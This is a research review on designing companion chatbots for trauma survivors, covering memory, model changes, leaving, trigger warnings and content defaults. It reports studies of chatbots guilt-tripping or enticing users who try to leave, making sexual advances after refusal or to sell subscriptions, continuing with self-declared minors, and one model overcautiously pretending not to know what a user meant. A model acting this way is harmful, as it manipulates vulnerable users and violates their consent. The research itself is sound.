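In December 2014, Facebook's Year in Review feature showed the web designer Eric Meyer a photograph of his daughter, who had died that year, surrounded by drawings of people dancing. Meyer wrote that nobody had intended it. The software had picked a popular picture. A companion chatbot that brings up a painful memory could be worse, because the reminder seems to come from someone who knows what the memory means.

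Guo and colleagues interviewed eight users about what their AI companions remembered. One said her companion kept returning to details of a painful experience after she had tried to move on. Another was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked whether she was okay, because she had been low two days earlier. But the users also liked companions that recalled shared experiences, and found it frustrating to give the same information twice.

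A company can handle a traumatic disclosure in three ways.

| Policy | Benefit to the user | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Store it silently | She never has to explain again | It may resurface at a bad moment, and she may not know the company has it |
| Ask before storing it | She decides | The question may interrupt her or feel bureaucratic |
| Never store it | Nothing can resurface or leak later | She may have to retell the story, or meet the same painful theme in a role-play |

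Guo and colleagues found no agreement among participants on the best way to control a companion's memory. One participant wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, while others wanted to inspect, correct or delete what it had stored. These wishes are compatible, because keeping information, using it and mentioning it are separate permissions. For example, a user might want a chatbot to keep sexual violence out of her stories without ever mentioning why.

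The team turned the interviews into a set of instructions called Reconsider. For each stored item, the model checks whether it is still true, whether the user has allowed this use, whether it would help, whether now is the right time, and how much can be concluded from it. The model then ignores the item, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks the user first. In one test, a user wanted to celebrate after an exam. A model with only brief instructions suggested putting aside her sleeplessness and her worries about "possibly failing", which brought them up. With Reconsider, the model acknowledged some recent tension and suggested a meal or a film.

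Across 400 pairs of replies from five models, two AI judges preferred Reconsider by 15 and 23 percentage points. No users rated the replies. In a follow-up on two models, both versions included the same general advice on conversation and the lead shrank to 6 and 8 points, so part of the original lead came from that advice.

A chatbot can be too cautious. Another test user had been worried about a delayed project and a lease, and wrote that "that thing" was keeping her awake. With Reconsider, one model replied that it could not guess what she meant, although it had a record of both worries. Both judges preferred the reply that named the project and the lease. If a survivor writes "it happened again", a chatbot that responds as if it had no record forces her to start from the beginning.

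The best default is probably to keep a traumatic disclosure only for the current conversation. At a natural pause, the chatbot can ask once, without repeating any details, whether the user wants it to remember anything for next time. If they agree, it can often store a preference without the event behind it. For example, "no sexual violence in stories" is enough to protect them and reveals much less if somebody else opens the app. The chatbot should mention a stored trauma only when the user brings the subject up. Records of low moods should expire, since one participant thought a week was long enough to keep them.

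Direct but weak evidence supports holding back from mentioning painful memories. Asking permission before storing them rests only on principle, because nobody has compared it with the alternatives, although some users do want more control. Guo and colleagues warn that a request for permission can itself be an unwanted reminder, so the chatbot should ask once, in general terms.

### When the companion changes

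In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika's maker, Luka, responded by removing erotic role-play for everyone. Companions that had flirted with users a week earlier began answering "let's change the subject". Users wrote that they felt heartbroken and sexually rejected, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide hotlines. In late March, the company let users who had joined before February go back to the old version.

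De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared Reddit posts from before and after the update and found signs of mourning and worse mental health. They attribute this to users feeling that they had lost the original companion, although the app still worked and the avatar remained. They also surveyed 101 Replika users, who on average felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. These users were volunteers from Replika forums, so they were probably more attached than most.

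Later changes had similar effects. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, some users described losing a friend. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 such disruptions, from shutdowns to new limits on chat history, and measured the reaction to 19 of them in about 7 million Reddit posts and comments. At the onset of an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%. The odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5%, but that estimate is uncertain, with a range from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. If 2 posts in 100 had contained suicidal language before, an increase of that size would make it about 2.2.

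When a company removed or sharply restricted something that sustained users' relationships with the chatbot, such as a model or romantic role-play, the effect on the odds of suicidal expression was about 1.5 times as large as for other changes. Loneliness also rose more when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using the old model for a while. Of the 30 disruptions, 22 came without such help and 20 without adequate notice.

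These figures exaggerate the typical effect because Do and colleagues mostly selected changes that had provoked complaints. They used software that detects distress from word patterns, so it could classify a post warning that the change might drive someone to suicide as suicidal expression. Reddit posts also reflect the mood of a forum and don't measure its members' health.

The evidence on advance notice is mixed. In Do and colleagues' data, lack of notice made no clear difference to the immediate reaction, but expressions of depression grew faster over the next two weeks when there had been no notice. In a small experiment, *No Time to Say Goodbye*, 26 people talked to an AI companion that ended the interaction either suddenly or after a warning. The warning reduced their sense of loss, especially among those who had become most attached (*d* = -1.55, against -0.81 for the others). However,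 losing a companion met in an experiment is not much like losing one after two years. The companion app Soulmate gave its users about a week's notice before closing, and many of the 58 who answered a researcher's questions still described the loss as a death.

A company should also make clear whether a change is final. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of five Reddit communities, found that users who thought a change was reversible could get stuck repeatedly trying to fix their companion, while those who ended the relationship themselves had more closure. Replika's users spent weeks not knowing whether the old version would return.

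By default, the company should announce in advance what will change, when, and whether the change is permanent, and let users export their conversations and say goodbye. Where it is safe, the company should also keep the old version available for a time. One small experiment provides direct evidence for giving notice. The evidence for practical help is also direct, but observational.

Safety can conflict with continuity. Half of the 30 disruptions were at least partly responses to safety concerns, laws or other outside rules, and a company that discovers a model is encouraging self-harm cannot leave it running for three months for the sake of continuity. Protective defaults therefore disrupt users least when they are in place from the first day. A user loses nothing when a companion declines violent role-play they have never had with it, but may feel rejected if it used to take part.

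### Letting people leave

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before leaving, and some companion apps use that moment to try to keep them talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations on three chatbots, and in more than half of the longest ones. They then had GPT-4o pose as a user on six popular companion apps, exchange four messages with the companion and say goodbye. Of the 1,200 replies to these goodbyes, 43% used a manipulative tactic, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?") or an enticement like the offer of a selfie. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that five of the six apps did this, so a companion app can evidently operate without such tactics.

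In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment, and angry messages from users trying to leave still count as engagement. The tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app, so they may not pay off commercially.

Companion chatbots can put pressure on users long before a goodbye. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that often expressed needs, and one woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. Namvarpour and colleagues found that teenagers felt guilt and obligation even though they knew they were talking to an AI, which suggests that an AI label would not protect people from this pressure. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* links needy chatbots to unhealthy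 dependence. It describes a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms.

A companion chatbot that acts hurt when a user logs off may feel uncomfortably familiar to someone who has left a controlling partner. No study has tested this with survivors, but designers don't need one to justify dropping the tactic, because it doesn't benefit users.

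By default, a chatbot should never claim to need the user. When she says goodbye, it should answer warmly and briefly, without a question or teaser that gives her a reason to stay. "Good night, I hope tomorrow is easier" is enough. This default has the best direct evidence of any in this section, although the experiments measured engagement and resentment, not lasting distress. Users who enjoy a companion that misses them can ask for one in a role-play. If a goodbye could mean suicide, the chatbot should instead treat it as a possible crisis.

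## Deciding whether to warn before a sensitive theme

A content warning is a notice that upcoming material may be distressing. People usually call it a trigger warning when it concerns reminders of past trauma. A chatbot could give one whenever a conversation nears suicide, sexual violence or another painful subject, and a cautious company might make this the default. Psychologists have been testing warnings since about 2018 with literary passages, photographs and films. None of the experiments below used a chatbot, but their main findings are consistent enough to be evidence against a standard warning before every sensitive theme.

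### The two purposes of a warning

*Students’ Beliefs About Trigger Warnings* (Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis, 2024) names two purposes of trigger warnings. They let people prepare emotionally, so that the material upsets them less, or avoid it altogether. A rape survivor who learns that the next chapter of a novel contains a rape can brace herself or skip it. Trigger warnings began as protection for people with traumatic memories and later spread to material that might upset anyone.

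Trigger warnings vary widely in form. Some on social media consist only of "TW". *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature* describes much longer warnings at universities, which mention possible negative reactions and list local mental health services.

Critics object that a warning can itself make people anxious. They also say it encourages people to avoid reminders of trauma, whereas PTSD treatment often has patients confront them.

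### The pooled results

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023) combined the results of every eligible experiment they could find. Their search returned 407 records, and 12 studies qualified, according to *Trigger warnings*, an article on The Mental Elf, a site that explains mental health research. They included only warnings that said the material might stir up memories or emotions from past experiences, which ruled out film age ratings. In most of the studies, researchers randomly assigned people to see a warning or not and measured their reactions in the same session.

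The results apply to trauma survivors as well as other people. The British Psychological Society article *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* (2023) reports that only two of the 144 effect sizes in the analysis came from samples without any survivors.

| Outcome | Studies | Effect of a warning (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory anxiety (distress after the warning but before the material) | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
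| Distress after the material | 9 | 0.02 | -0.05 to 0.10 |
| Avoidance of the material | 5 | 0.06 | -0.09 to 0.21 |
| Comprehension of the material | 3 | 0.06 | -0.02 to 0.14 |

The effect sizes come from the 2022 preprint, as reported in Life in Mind's *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, a summary on an Australian suicide prevention site. The numbers of studies come from *Caution*, the Association for Psychological Science (APS) summary of the published version. The published abstract gives no effect sizes, so the final figures may differ slightly. Both the abstract and the preprint report that warnings raise anticipatory anxiety and do not change distress or learning. The abstract is more cautious about avoidance, describing the findings as mixed, with warnings either making no difference or, in some circumstances, leading more people to view the material.

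An effect of 0.43 means that the average person who has read a warning is more anxious beforehand than about 67% of people who have not, compared with 50% if warnings had no effect. The confidence interval is wide, so the true figure could be from about 54% to 78%. This anxiety is brief, but warned and unwarned people were equally distressed after seeing the material, and the narrow interval around that result makes even a small benefit from warnings unlikely. As APS explains, warnings typically tell people that they may become distressed without telling them how to reduce the distress.

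Warnings may also cause the most extra anxiety in the people they are meant to protect. *Trigger warning* (Bellet, Jones and McNally, 2018) cites an earlier experiment in which a warning raised physical signs of anxiety, more so in people with severe PTSD symptoms.

### Effects on how people see themselves

Some experiments also bear on the worry that trauma-informed care teaches people to see themselves as damaged.

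Bellet and colleagues recruited 270 American adults who had never experienced a major trauma and asked them to read passages from literature, including the murder scene in *Crime and Punishment*. About half saw a warning before each of the most distressing passages. The warning said the passage might trigger anxiety, "especially in those who have a history of trauma". Afterwards, everyone imagined going through a traumatic event and rated statements about how badly it would affect them. On 100-point scales, the warned group rated both themselves and other people about 5 points more vulnerable than the unwarned group did.

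These differences were small and only just reached statistical significance. The groups did not differ on a test of automatic associations between the self and vulnerability. On average, the warnings did not change how anxious the passages made people, but they increased anxiety among those who strongly believed that words can cause harm.

Jones, Bellet and McNally (2020), in *Helping or Harming?*, repeated the experiment with 451 trauma survivors. The warnings did not help them, including those with probable PTSD and those whose own trauma matched the passage. The evidence was ambiguous for some of the effects found in 2018 and favoured no effect for others, so a designer should not put much weight on the claim that warnings make people feel fragile.

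Jones and colleagues did find substantial evidence that survivors who had read warnings saw their trauma as more central to their identity. People who see their trauma this way tend to have worse PTSD symptoms, although that correlation doesn't show which causes the other. In APS's *The Following News Release Contains Potentially Disturbing Content*, Jones expressed surprise that a few warnings in a short experiment could change how people view their trauma. The participants answered the questions in the same session, so the change may have faded within the hour. But a companion chatbot used every day could give hundreds of warnings.

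Even if the effect turns out to be small, a chatbot can easily avoid the riskiest wording. It can say that a story includes a car crash without adding that this may be hard for the user as a survivor. Nobody has tested whether the reference to trauma causes the effect, but leaving it out has no downside.

### Why people look anyway

If warnings don't prepare people for sensitive material, they might still help them avoid it. Instagram's sensitive-content screens offer a good test. The app blurs some photographs behind a warning, which users can tap to see the image. In *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat*, 80% to 85% of participants either said they would uncover such a photograph or did so when they had the choice. People with more severe symptoms, such as those of depression, were no more likely to leave it covered.

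People also keep uncovering screened photographs after the first one. Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi (2024), in *To look or not to look*, showed participants a series of screened photographs among neutral and pleasant ones. Most uncovered the first, and many continued. *A nervous wait* (2023) reports on 263 American adults who spent five minutes on an imitation Instagram feed. On average, they uncovered 71% of the screened photographs. About half uncovered all of them, and about 5% uncovered none. In later experiments in the same paper, the screens made people anxious even when they could not see the photographs underneath, and did not soften their reactions when they could.

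Participants in a laboratory task may assume that they are supposed to look. In the five-minute experiment, 34 people gave this as their reason for uncovering photographs, and the researchers excluded them. A diary study of ordinary social media use largely avoids this problem. In Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025), 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a daily record for a week of the trigger warnings they saw and what they did next. Nearly 90% of those who saw a warning chose to view the content, mostly out of curiosity. Trauma history and PTSD symptoms made no significant difference.

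The diary study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many would have looked without a warning. Some experiments suggest that warnings attract people. In one described by BPS, participants chose between articles with and without trigger warnings, and picked those with warnings more often. Psychologists call this the forbidden-fruit effect, meaning that something becomes more tempting when it seems off limits.

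Victoria Bridgland, who led the diary study, offers a second explanation. Warnings are often so vague that people wonder what they would be missing and can find out only by looking. This explanation is more useful to designers because it suggests that fewer people would look if the warning named the content.

A warning that names the theme might help survivors recognise the particular material they want to avoid. The studies measured vulnerability mainly by people's general symptoms, not by their particular triggers. A man who survived a house fire may want to avoid footage of fires but not footage of surgery. He couldn't tell from "This photo contains sensitive content" which of the two he was about to see.

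### Naming the content

Simister's doctoral thesis, *Beyond the blur* (2024), tested this remedy on screens like those Instagram places over sensitive photographs. People uncovered photographs most often when the screen, like Instagram's, gave no information about them, and least often when it described the content.

The description in a warning has to be short. In *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2024), people who saw brief descriptions were no more anxious than people who saw the usual vague screens, while detailed descriptions increased anxiety more. In a second experiment, participants saw a single screen and could uncover the photograph behind it. Most did, and the photograph distressed them about equally whether or not they had read a brief description first.

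A brief description therefore helps some people decide whether to go ahead, but it doesn't make the material less upsetting for those who do. People were no more anxious with a brief description than with a vague screen, but a vague screen also makes people anxious, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a brief description causes more anxiety than saying nothing.

A recent film experiment supports naming the content but conflicts with the finding about detail. In *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* (Setionago, 2026), 143 healthy adults watched 12 minutes of film containing physical and sexual violence and a fatal car accident. Beforehand, one group read a detailed warning that described the violence and mentioned possible reactions, such as anxiety or unwanted memories. A second group read only that the film might be distressing, and a third saw an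 ordinary age restriction. The warnings made no difference to anxiety before or after the film. Over the next three days, however, people who had read the vague warning had more unwanted memories of the film than those who had read the detailed one. They had also felt less able to cope with such memories. The age-restriction group did not have this increase, which suggests that the vague warning did harm rather than that the detailed one protected people.

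The researchers suspect that a vague threat keeps people on the lookout for danger. *How to Design a Trigger Warning* (Willems, Glombiewski and colleagues, 2026), a later conference abstract covering two studies, recommends that warnings specify both the content and the likely emotional reactions.

Vague warnings did worst in both lines of research, but the results differ on whether detail raises anxiety, perhaps because "detail" meant different things. The detailed screens described a single photograph more fully, while the detailed film warning named the kinds of scenes in a 12-minute film. The case for listing possible reactions is weaker because the film experiment changed the information about content and reactions together, so it can't show that listing reactions helped. A chatbot that names the content without predicting the user's feelings keeps the better-supported part of the warning.

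Self-harm is one important exception to naming the content in a warning. *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* (Marchant, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2022 survey of 5,294 people, most of them aged 16 or 17 and 95% with a history of self-harm. Almost 40% said a self-harm warning would make them more likely to look at a post, while about a third said it would make them less likely. Answers to another question appear to strongly support naming the content, as 64.3% said they would be "very likely" to click on a post with a generic content warning, but only 15.1% said so of a post with a warning specific to self-harm.

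These answers come from volunteers and describe what people think they would do. Still, they suggest that the same label can steer some people away from self-harm content and help others find it.

### The case for keeping warnings

Large majorities want warnings. Bellet and colleagues found 80% support among participants in the United States, and Sevincer and colleagues found 83% among German students. Some of this support rests on a mistaken belief, since 31% of the German students expected a warning to reduce their distress at the material. But 60% expected a warning to make them feel worse beforehand, so many people want warnings despite knowing the main drawback.

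People who want warnings may simply want a choice. A reader who commented on APS's news release wrote that trigger warnings developed on message boards for survivors of sexual abuse, where they let people decide whether to read a post. On this view, experiments that measure distress don't test the main purpose of warnings. Similarly, a patient may want a nurse to say when the needle is coming, even if it hurts just as much. According to APS, Bridgland still gives warnings in her own classes but tells students that the warnings won't change how the material makes them feel.

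This argument holds only if the warning gives people information they can use to decide whether to continue. A content description does this, and so does a warning in a survivors' forum where everyone knows roughly what the posts are about. A chatbot's generic notice that "this topic may be sensitive" does not.

Supporters also say that warnings show care and build trust. In *Applying Trauma‐Informed Principles to Support Learner Engagement and Wellbeing*, a study of UK medical education, participants valued warnings because they let students prepare without having to reveal a trauma. That fits universal precaution well. *Sending Signals* (Pratt, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested whether warnings build trust by showing 738 American students short videos of lecturers talking about trauma. Overall, students did not trust a lecturer more for giving a trigger warning, although 88.6% of them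 supported warnings.

Students rated lecturers as more caring (*d* = 0.41) and felt psychologically safer (*d* = 0.23) when the lecturers said that the classroom was a safe space and that students should feel free to disengage if the material became too distressing. The benefit shrank or disappeared when the lecturer gave a trigger warning first. The message also made lecturers seem more left-wing and more supportive of censorship, so the phrase "safe space" may not be worth copying. The permission to disengage is more promising, although the experiment did not test it separately. It may matter less in a chat, which users can leave without being seen.

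Seeing images or hearing the names of people who have died can distress some Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people and violate strongly held cultural prohibitions, according to The Mental Elf. A warning lets them observe the prohibition, so it is worth keeping even if studies find that warnings don't reduce distress. A chatbot that serves Australians should therefore warn users before it names or shows a deceased person from these communities, unless the user has already named that person. This recommendation follows from SAMHSA's principle on cultural issues and has not been tested experimentally.

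Evidence on young people is also limited. The 12 pooled studies were of adults, mostly in a single session. According to the Mental Elf article, young people often tell its writers that they find warnings helpful. In *#BeSeen*, a British study of young people's views on self-harm images, some participants wanted warnings and others wanted platforms to block the images altogether. The diary study and the self-harm survey included some 16- and 17-year-olds, but neither tested whether warnings changed how distressed they felt, and there is even less evidence on younger teenagers.

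Single sessions also tell us little about the effects of repeated warnings. The slight anticipatory anxiety from each warning might add up over months, or people might stop noticing the warnings. Either would be a reason for a chatbot not to warn several times a day.

### What transfers to a chatbot

Participants in most of these experiments read warnings on a screen, as they would in a chat, so the findings apply to chatbots more easily than those of most clinical research. The main difference is that a chatbot writes its own material and can make it less graphic. Experiments on distress usually give everyone the same passage, photograph or film to isolate the effect of the warning, and Instagram can't rewrite a photograph either.

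Leaving out graphic detail will probably help a distressed reader more than any warning placed before the full scene. If a user asks for the plot of *Crime and Punishment*, the chatbot can say that Raskolnikov murders a pawnbroker and her sister without describing the wounds. Ratings that Bellet and colleagues collected while preparing their experiment offer a little support for this. They had 50 people rate 40 passages, and the ones that provoked the most anxiety contained graphic descriptions of violence, injury or death. Passages on the same themes without graphic detail provoked less. The passages also differed in other ways, so this was not a proper test of the effect of detail.

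In The Mental Elf, people who work on the #chatsafe guidelines make a similar argument about what people post online. They think the way someone shares distressing information matters more than whether a warning comes first. The guidelines ask young people not to describe methods of self-harm or suicide, with or without a warning. A survey of 3,549 Australians supports this advice. *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?* (Robinson, La Sala and colleagues, 2025) found that about 17% of respondents who had self-harmed said they had done so as a result of content they had seen online, and about 70% of those had used the same or a similar method. A chatbot should therefore leave out details of methods altogether rather than offer them behind a warning, especially when the warning itself may attract the people most at risk.

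A chatbot can also ask a question and wait for the answer. On Instagram, a curious user can either see the photograph or learn nothing more. A chatbot can offer a third option, such as a summary that satisfies most of the curiosity without the distressing detail. It still has to ask plainly, because a teaser like "Something terrible happens next. Are you sure you want to know?" will lead most people to say yes. A company can spare users some of these questions with pre-selected content settings, which one trial has tested.

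A warning is pointless when the user has already raised the theme. A woman who writes that her partner hit her last night knows that the conversation is about domestic violence, and a warning may suggest that her experience is too unpleasant to discuss. In a study by Marchant and colleagues, about 90% of people whose posts social media platforms had removed for showing self-harm scars said the removal was harmful or extremely harmful. A warning is much milder than a removal, but it can also make someone's own story seem like a rule violation.

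The chatbot may still need to warn the user if its answer will go into much more detail than the user did. Someone who mentions a rape and asks whether to see a doctor may not expect a step-by-step account of a forensic examination. The chatbot can say that the examination is optional, give the practical information first, and offer to explain the physical steps.

Zhang, Gupta and colleagues interviewed 15 social media users and found that inconsistent warnings confused them. Consistency is harder to achieve with a language model than with a photograph app. A model instructed only to "warn about sensitive topics" might warn before mentioning a funeral in one conversation and describe a stabbing without warning in another. The instruction should therefore give a criterion the model can apply from the conversation, such as whether its next message will contain graphic or unexpected material.

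### Three versions of one message

Suppose a user's book club has chosen a novel, and she asks a chatbot what happens in the second half, which includes a rape. The chatbot could begin in three ways.

| Version | Message | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Generic warning | "Warning: this answer contains sensitive content that may be distressing. Do you want to continue?" | She can't tell whether the content is something she wants to avoid, so she probably continues, a little more anxious |
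| Brief description with an alternative | "The second half includes a rape. I can tell you how the story ends without going into it, or cover the whole plot. Which would you prefer?" | She knows what the content is and can get an answer either way, but has to wait one more turn |
| No warning | "In the second half, a colleague rapes Anna, and the rest of the book follows the trial." | She gets her answer at once, but has no chance to decline the subject |

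The generic warning is the worst of the three. It raises her anxiety, as warnings usually do, but doesn't help her prepare and gives her almost no information to base a decision on. If the film experiment's finding is right, it may even leave her with more unwanted memories than no warning would.

The choice between the other two is closer than it looks. Both mention the rape in a few plain words, so the brief description can't shield a survivor from the word, and the experiments don't suggest that it would leave her less distressed. Its advantage is that she can decline the rest, which matters more as the rest becomes longer or more graphic. Asking first is worthwhile if she has requested a detailed summary of every chapter, but fussy if the chatbot needs only the one sentence in the last row.

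By default, a chatbot should not give generic warnings, and it should leave graphic detail out of painful material unless the user asks for it. When an answer needs only a brief, plain mention of a difficult theme, the chatbot should give it without a warning. Before sharing material that is graphic or that the user could not have expected, it should name the content in a few words, offer a less detailed alternative and wait for the user's reply. It should not warn users about a theme they raised themselves, but it should give warnings to anyone who asks for them.

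If someone chooses the graphic version, the chatbot could also suggest a way to cope. Simister found that photographs distressed people less when they read an on-screen instruction to distract themselves or think about the image differently. Unlike an ordinary warning, such an instruction gives people something to do about their distress. Repeating it before every sad subject would become tiresome, so it is best kept for intense material.

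The evidence against generic warnings is transferred but fairly strong, because a dozen studies, most of them including trauma survivors, reached similar conclusions. The evidence for brief descriptions is also transferred but weaker. Much of it comes from studies using photographs and from a single group of researchers, and the self-harm survey shows that a description can attract some people. The evidence for coping instructions is transferred from one thesis. Only principle supports offering a less detailed alternative and omitting warnings when the user raised the theme.

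## Setting content defaults and getting consent to intense content

A company chooses a default content setting before its users have said what they want. The best evidence on how much that default matters comes from an experiment by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, and the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company. The experiment used a mock social media platform, but a chatbot's sign-up page can offer the same choice.

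### The effect of pre-selecting a setting

In *How does the design of social media content controls shape users’ choice?* (Shakhina, Skotida and colleagues, 2025), 3,500 UK adults signed up to a social media platform and chose between "All content types" and "Reduced sensitive content". They then scrolled through 24 posts, of which 12 contained hate, violence or misinformation under the first setting and two under the second.

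With nothing pre-selected, 24.4% chose reduced content. Pre-selecting "All content types" lowered this to 14.9%, while showing examples of sensitive content on the page raised it to 29.4%. The main trial did not pre-select the reduced setting, so the Behavioural Insights Team ran a small follow-up that did, and 42% chose it. For a company with 100,000 new users, these percentages would mean:

| Sign-up page | Users who choose reduced content | Change |
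|---|---|---|
| Nothing pre-selected | 24,400 | (baseline) |
| "All content types" pre-selected | 14,900 | 9,500 fewer |
| Nothing pre-selected, examples shown | 29,400 | 5,000 more |
| "Reduced sensitive content" pre-selected | 42,000 | 17,600 more |

About 15,000 of these users would switch to reduced content if it weren't the default, and 58,000 would switch to seeing everything if that weren't the default. The remaining 27,000 or so would keep whichever default the company set.

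These numbers are rough. The researchers designed the trial to test whether people would keep their first choice, so they treated the effects on the first choice as exploratory and did not correct them for multiple comparisons. The 42% is even less certain, because the follow-up ran separately after the trial. But the direction of the effect fits a large body of research on defaults.

Few people changed the setting later. After browsing, 87% of those who had seen the page with nothing pre-selected kept their first choice, and the other groups did not differ significantly. Across the whole trial, 320 people switched to reduced content, and the most common reason, given by 43% of them, was that something had upset them. Changing the setting after an upsetting scene is too late to protect a trauma survivor from that scene.

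Prompting users to check their settings helps only a little. Ofcom's *Behavioural insights to empower social media users* (2024) describes a second experiment in which everyone started on "All content types". Only 4% of those who received no prompt checked the setting, compared with 17% to 23% of those who received one. Even with prompts, no more than 13% ended up on the reduced setting.

People seemed even more likely to keep protective defaults in Ofcom's *Protective defaults for social media platforms* (2026), a trial with 8,918 adults and teenagers. Among those who looked at their settings, 92% kept all the protective ones, and asking people to confirm a change made no difference. These settings covered location sharing, contacts and direct messages, and participants gained nothing by changing them because the mock platform had no messaging. The result may not apply to companion apps,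 where someone who joins for erotic role-play has a strong reason to change a setting that blocks it.

The case for a protective default is stronger for a chatbot than for social media. Social media feeds show people posts they didn't ask for, so a reduced setting may hide some they would have liked. Chatbot users who want a darker story need only ask once, and the default spares people who would have accepted any setting from a graphic scene they never wanted.

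### How many choices to offer

A single switch for "sensitive content" suits few survivors, because triggers differ from person to person. A woman who has survived rape may enjoy murder mysteries and want only sexual violence left out of them.

More specific controls also seem to get more use. Ofcom's *Unlocking choice* (2025) reports a trial of several ways to present content settings, with over 3,650 UK adults. Granular choices did best, with more than seven in ten participants using them to reduce sensitive content. This figure is not directly comparable with the 24.4% in the earlier trial, since someone who limits just one type of content probably counts as using the controls. Changes in wording had no effect, and visual cues led more people to choose safer settings but sometimes seemed less trustworthy.

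*Empowered or overwhelmed* (2026), by Parent Zone, a British organisation that works on families' online lives, warns that a growing number of tools can place unreasonable burdens on users. A story app could reasonably offer four categories, such as sexual content, sexual violence, graphic injury and abuse within relationships, with a short example of each and an optional box for anything else. When users adjust a setting, the app should tell them what has changed, as Ofcom's *User empowerment and content control tools* suggests for social media feeds.

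General assistants shouldn't ask about intense content at sign-up, because a person who wants help with a spreadsheet would find a question about sexual violence bizarre. The assistant can start with the protective setting and ask only if the user requests intense fiction.

### Unsolicited sexual content

Content settings protect people only if the chatbot follows them. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 Google Play reviews of Replika from September 2017 to October 2023. After removing very short and very long reviews, they kept 35,105 negative ones and found complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot in 800 of them.

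In 177 of these reviews, the chatbot persisted with sexual behaviour, often after the user had refused. A further 106 reviews described unwanted sexual photos or requests for photos, and 93 described advances that led to an offer of a paid subscription. In 85, a safety feature failed, and the chatbot carried on after users had voted down replies, told it to stop or chosen a non-romantic relationship. One user had chosen the "brother" setting to avoid flirtation. Another wanted a friend but received romantic selfies while upset about her boyfriend. Some reviews fell into more than one group, and 317 were too vague to classify.

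The 800 complaints make up about 0.5% of the reviews collected, but that is not the share of users who were harassed, because most users never write a review and the software that searched for complaints probably missed some. Complaints surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars began sending selfies, including erotic ones, and fell after the company restricted sexual features in February 2023. Press coverage may have prompted some of the complaints, but the timing suggests that product decisions caused much of the problem.

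Replika ran on much weaker language models then, but newer research on companion chatbots has found similar complaints. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions of AI romance, classified 665 posts, about a fifth of its sample, as describing risky or undesired behaviour by chatbots. Many of the users reported unsolicited or exaggerated sexual advances. A woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* said her companion "turns every topic into something sexual". One participant in *Beyond Her* (2026) tested how far a character would go sexually, while another found that characters became too suggestive when he was not looking for that.

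In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,078 Reddit posts by Character.AI users and found far more frustration about too little sexual content than about too much. They also examined users' descriptions of 2,468 characters. Of the most popular characters, 63% set up an intimate relationship and 22% involved violence or abuse. Many people evidently want intense stories, and a company that bans such stories may drive users to less regulated services.

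Sex may still be a small part of what most people want from companions. *Me and My Bot* (2026) found that under 8% of relationship-focused posts in Reddit companion communities centred on sexual role-play. But some of those communities prohibit explicit posts, and people might not discuss their sexual role-play with strangers.

Some users received sexual content they had not requested, while others requested it and didn't get it. These two complaints do not require opposite defaults. By default, a chatbot should never introduce sexual content, whatever an adult may later ask for. It should also never use a sexual advance to sell a subscription.

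### Adult modes and age limits

Replika removed erotic role-play and then partly restored it. Character.AI, by contrast, filtered sexual replies while accepting users as young as 13 in the United States. Kieserman and colleagues report that in October 2025 Character.AI announced it would ban people under 18.

An age limit works only if the company can enforce it. Replika's reviewers included 21 people who said they were minors, and some reported that the sexual role-play continued after they told the chatbot they were underage. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* says a range of UK services have rapidly adopted age checks, but the checks vary in quality. In expert comments published by the Science Media Centre, one researcher said young people treat weak checks like a "keep off the grass" sign. The researcher added that young people see stronger checks, such as facial age estimation,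 as effective but encounter them less often.

Pre-selecting safer settings can help younger users, but it can't replace an age limit. In Ofcom's *Boosting Children's Safety Online* (2025), 69% of children kept a pre-selected option not to have harmful content recommended to them. Almost a third did not, so a company should block sexual role-play for minors instead of turning it off by default.

Age limits on accounts also don't restrict the ages of characters. Kieserman and colleagues found that 20% of Character.AI characters were between 13 and 17, and nothing stopped adults from creating such characters and making them flirtatious. A chatbot should refuse sexual scenes with child characters no matter who asks.

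For adults, an adult mode should be off by default, and turning it on should only allow the chatbot to write sexual content on request. A user who verifies her age and turns it on to discuss her sex life has not asked the chatbot to make sexual advances. There is direct but observational evidence against unsolicited advances. The other advice here on adult modes is based on principle.

### Four things companies call consent

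Accepting a service's terms is the weakest form of consent, because people rarely read them. In the WeConnect trial, only five of the roughly 700 people who saw the basic sign-up page clicked "Learn more" to read examples of sensitive content. Of the people offered a short, optional tutorial, 73% skipped it. Terms can set out what the company may do, but accepting them doesn't show that a user wanted a particular scene.

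A content setting indicates what someone wanted when they chose it, but they may be in a different state of mind when the chatbot applies it. For example, a man who allows graphic violence when he is in a good mood may later open the app on the anniversary of an attack. The setting will still be on, even though he would not choose it that day.
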